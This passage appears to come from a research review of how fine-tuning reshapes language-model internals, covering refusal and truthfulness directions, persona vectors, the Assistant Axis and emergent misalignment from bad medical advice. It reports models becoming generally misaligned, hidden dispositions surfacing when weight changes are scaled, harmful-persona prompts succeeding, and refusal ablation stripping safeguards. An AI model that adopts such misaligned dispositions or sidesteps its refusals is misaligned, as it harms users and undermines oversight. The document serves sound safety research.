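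Both papers suggest that KL regularisation explains why the weights changed so little, but neither tested this by training without it. Both used DPO's built-in reference model, which constrains probabilities rather than weights. A small learning rate or a short training run could also have kept the weights close to their original values. GPT-2's toxicity score more than halved, so its behaviour changed despite the small change in weights.

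### Truthfulness carries over better than refusal

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their tuned versions. They extracted a truthfulness direction from true and false statements, and a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests. The table shows how well the base model's directions worked in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with the tuned model's own. The first two rows are averages over six sets of statements.

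| Test in the tuned model | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified true and false statements | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Effect of steering on "true" or "false" answers (1 is a complete reversal) | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Harmful requests still refused after ablation (98% before) | 1% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused after steering (0% before) | 100% | 8% |

The base model's truthfulness direction worked as well on the tuned model as the tuned model's own direction, in both the probe and the steering test. This is good evidence that tuning preserved a representation the model can use. It does not show that the tuned model is as honest as the base model, because a model can represent a statement as false and still assert it.

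The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect in the tuned model. One reason may be that the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its direction may mostly have distinguished harmful topics from harmless ones. The effect also depended on the kind of tuning. In a version of Llama that had only supervised fine-tuning, adding the base direction made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but ablating it did not change refusals of harmful ones.

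Du and colleagues also found that tuning hardly changed where the model stores facts. They patched activations from a true statement into a false one, position by position, to find which ones changed the answer. Across seven datasets, the resulting maps for base and tuned Llama models correlated at 0.98 or higher. Activations from the base model usually worked when patched into the tuned model, but patching in the other direction often failed, so the tuned model had gained new representations but could still use the old ones.

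"Entropy neurons" make a model more or less certain without changing which token it ranks highest. In one study, these neurons were largely the same before and after tuning, so they do not explain why tuned models differ in confidence. The cause of that difference is still unknown.

The refusal direction also depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tuned three base models with supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on safety reasoning, and ORPO, a preference method. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced the most similar directions, while training on safety reasoning produced a more distinct one. None of the three methods uses a reference model, so the study does not show whether one would have kept the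 direction closer to the base model's.

The size of a change also varies by layer. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that one measure of the difference between base and tuned activations rose steeply in the last five layers. Researchers who examine only a middle layer could therefore underestimate how much tuning changed the model.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended difference directions to character traits and called the results persona vectors. As Lambert describes, the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, such as flattery of the user:

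1. Write instructions that bring out the trait and others that do not.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Average the activations for each group of answers, and subtract one average from the other.

The samples can be small. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses 100 answers per trait, from 20 questions each asked with five wordings of the instruction.

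To measure how fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector v, researchers can project the change in its average activation onto that vector:

shift = ( mean h after tuning − mean h before tuning ) · v / ‖v‖

A positive shift means that the tuned model's activations look more like those of a model showing the trait. The original and tuned models should be run on the same text. If each is run on its own answers, part of the shift will come from the different text rather than from the change in weights.

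Such shifts accompany changes in behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes experiments in which training on insecure code moved a model along an "evil" direction. Adding that direction to the activations caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed them. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice until 18.8% of the model's answers were misaligned, then computed the difference between misaligned and aligned answers at each of the 48 layers. Adding these directions to the original chat model made its answers misaligned without any change to its weights.

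Developers can also use persona vectors during training. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines a method that adds an unwanted trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning. This is meant to reduce how far fine-tuning moves the weights in that direction, so that the model lacks the trait once the developer removes the vector. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tests this method alongside the KL penalty and the activation penalty that barely reduced misalignment.

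### The default assistant and drift in conversation

A tuned model also has a default persona, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in activation space that marks this persona in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role. To find the direction, they subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for the default assistant.

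The resulting direction, called the Assistant Axis, closely matches the main way in which the roles differ from one another. The order of the roles along that main dimension was very similar in all three models (correlations above 0.92). Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name and a past. Steering towards it made them less likely to follow prompts that assign a harmful persona. Without steering, those prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

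This axis seems to have existed, at least in part, before tuning. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models along it, the models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or consultant. The base models already contained helpful human characters, and tuning apparently built the assistant on them and added features such as being an AI.

A model can move along the axis during a conversation. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message predicted the model's position well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but not how far it had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). The model seems to respond mostly to the current message,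 and the messages become more emotional or probing as a conversation goes on, so "drift" may be a misleading word for this movement.

In a further test, models answered a question in an assigned role and then received a harmful request. Models further from the assistant end of the axis complied more often, with moderate correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, because an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

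To limit such movement, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the activation's position along the axis:

h ← h − v · min( v · h − τ, 0 )

The method raises the position v · h to τ when it is below τ and otherwise changes nothing. Applying it to several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

Lu and colleagues did not test a KL penalty, and the movement they measured happens while the weights stay fixed. If the reference model also leaves its assistant persona when a user is distressed, a penalty for diverging from it would preserve the problem.

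The axis is only one way to describe the assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction as a measuring scale but does not treat it as the only direction for the persona. Coding also does not always keep a model in character. *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial changes of persona in some models during much longer coding sessions.

### Traces of fine-tuning on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, some gave harmful advice, some played a word-guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

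Researchers gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same 10,000 ordinary web texts, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then used two methods to translate these differences into words. The first finds the tokens that a difference makes more likely, which for a cat-loving model included "cat" and "kitty". The second adds the difference to the activations while the model answers ordinary prompts. When the differences came from a model trained on risky financial advice, a request for a joke produced talk of high-growth stocks.

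An AI agent given this information but not the training data identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, asking each one at most five questions. An agent that could only talk to the models succeeded for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its loss by always expecting baking. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned model's activation along the difference direction with the original model's value. Three small models then predicted the training documents less accurately. Two of them also predicted ordinary web text more accurately, as expected if they had overfit. The third had changed so much that replacing activations along any direction disrupted it.

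Adding one web text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Training on fewer documents had a similar trade-off.

The main experiments used no KL penalty. A KL penalty computed on ordinary web text would discourage traces of fine-tuning, at least where they change next-token probabilities. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no detectable trace, probably because its examples cover many subjects. The results therefore apply more to narrow fine-tuning than to preference tuning in general.

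### Similar outputs from different internals

A penalty on output probabilities cannot by itself fix a model's activations. Suppose the final layer computes the token scores as U · h, where U is a matrix of weights. For any invertible matrix A,

(U · A⁻¹) · (A · h) = U · h

If a model's activations change from h to A · h and its weights from U to U · A⁻¹, it still gives every text exactly the same probability. The KL divergence from the original model is therefore zero, although the activations may point in completely different directions. This difference is harmless because a simple change of coordinates undoes it.

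Internal representations can differ more when the divergence is small but not zero. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves by construction that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while no linear change of coordinates brings their representations close together. A fine-tuned model starts from its reference model's weights, so its representations will usually be much closer to the reference model's than those in the constructed pairs are to each other.

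The size of an internal change is also a poor predictor of its effects. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that KL divergence closely predicts forgetting (0.96), while the size of the change in activations predicts it much less well (0.52 to 0.55). This favours a penalty on outputs if the aim is to preserve skills. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting across its own models, methods and datasets, so the 0.96 figure may not hold generally.

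### The same harmful data with and without a penalty

To study emergent misalignment, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, with and without a KL penalty, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. The studies of toxicity, truthfulness and refusal did not make this comparison. Without the penalty, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. With a strong KL penalty computed on advice about other subjects, it gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to general questions.

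Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data did not produce a model that gave bad medical advice without becoming generally misaligned. General misalignment disappeared only when bad medical advice made up about one-twelfth of the data, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

With a weaker penalty, the model also appeared to have no general misalignment. The researchers then multiplied the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights:

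weights = original weights + s · change from fine-tuning

The factor s scales the change made by training, so s = 1 gives the model as trained. At higher values of s, the weakly penalised model gave misaligned answers to general questions. It had learned the general disposition, but the penalty had kept the change too small to show in its answers at s = 1. The strongly penalised models stayed aligned on general questions when scaled in the same way, so scaling alone is unlikely to have caused the misalignment.

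The weak penalty preserved the answers to the test questions but not the disposition behind them, while the strong penalty seems to have preserved both. A developer who tested only the answers would have judged the two penalties equally successful.

The conference paper *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models trained on different harmful datasets learn the same direction for general misalignment. With a KL penalty, models can also learn a separate direction for narrow misalignment, but the general direction fits the training data better.

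General misalignment also produced about twice as much divergence from the original chat model as narrow misalignment, even on medical questions. This may help explain why Kaczér and colleagues reduced general misalignment with a penalty on the harmful examples alone. If the two kinds of misalignment differ in their divergence on those examples, the penalty can favour the narrow kind. Part of the extra divergence may be because the general model had learned the data better.

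It is less clear why general misalignment fits medical data better. In the forum post's discussion, one of the researchers suggested that a narrowly misaligned model must first recognise a question as medical. Each time it fails, it gives the bad answer in the training data a very low probability, and the loss rises sharply. A reader objected that models recognise medical questions easily and could treat doubtful cases as medical. Another commenter thought that a change of personality is easier to learn than a rule that applies only in some cases.
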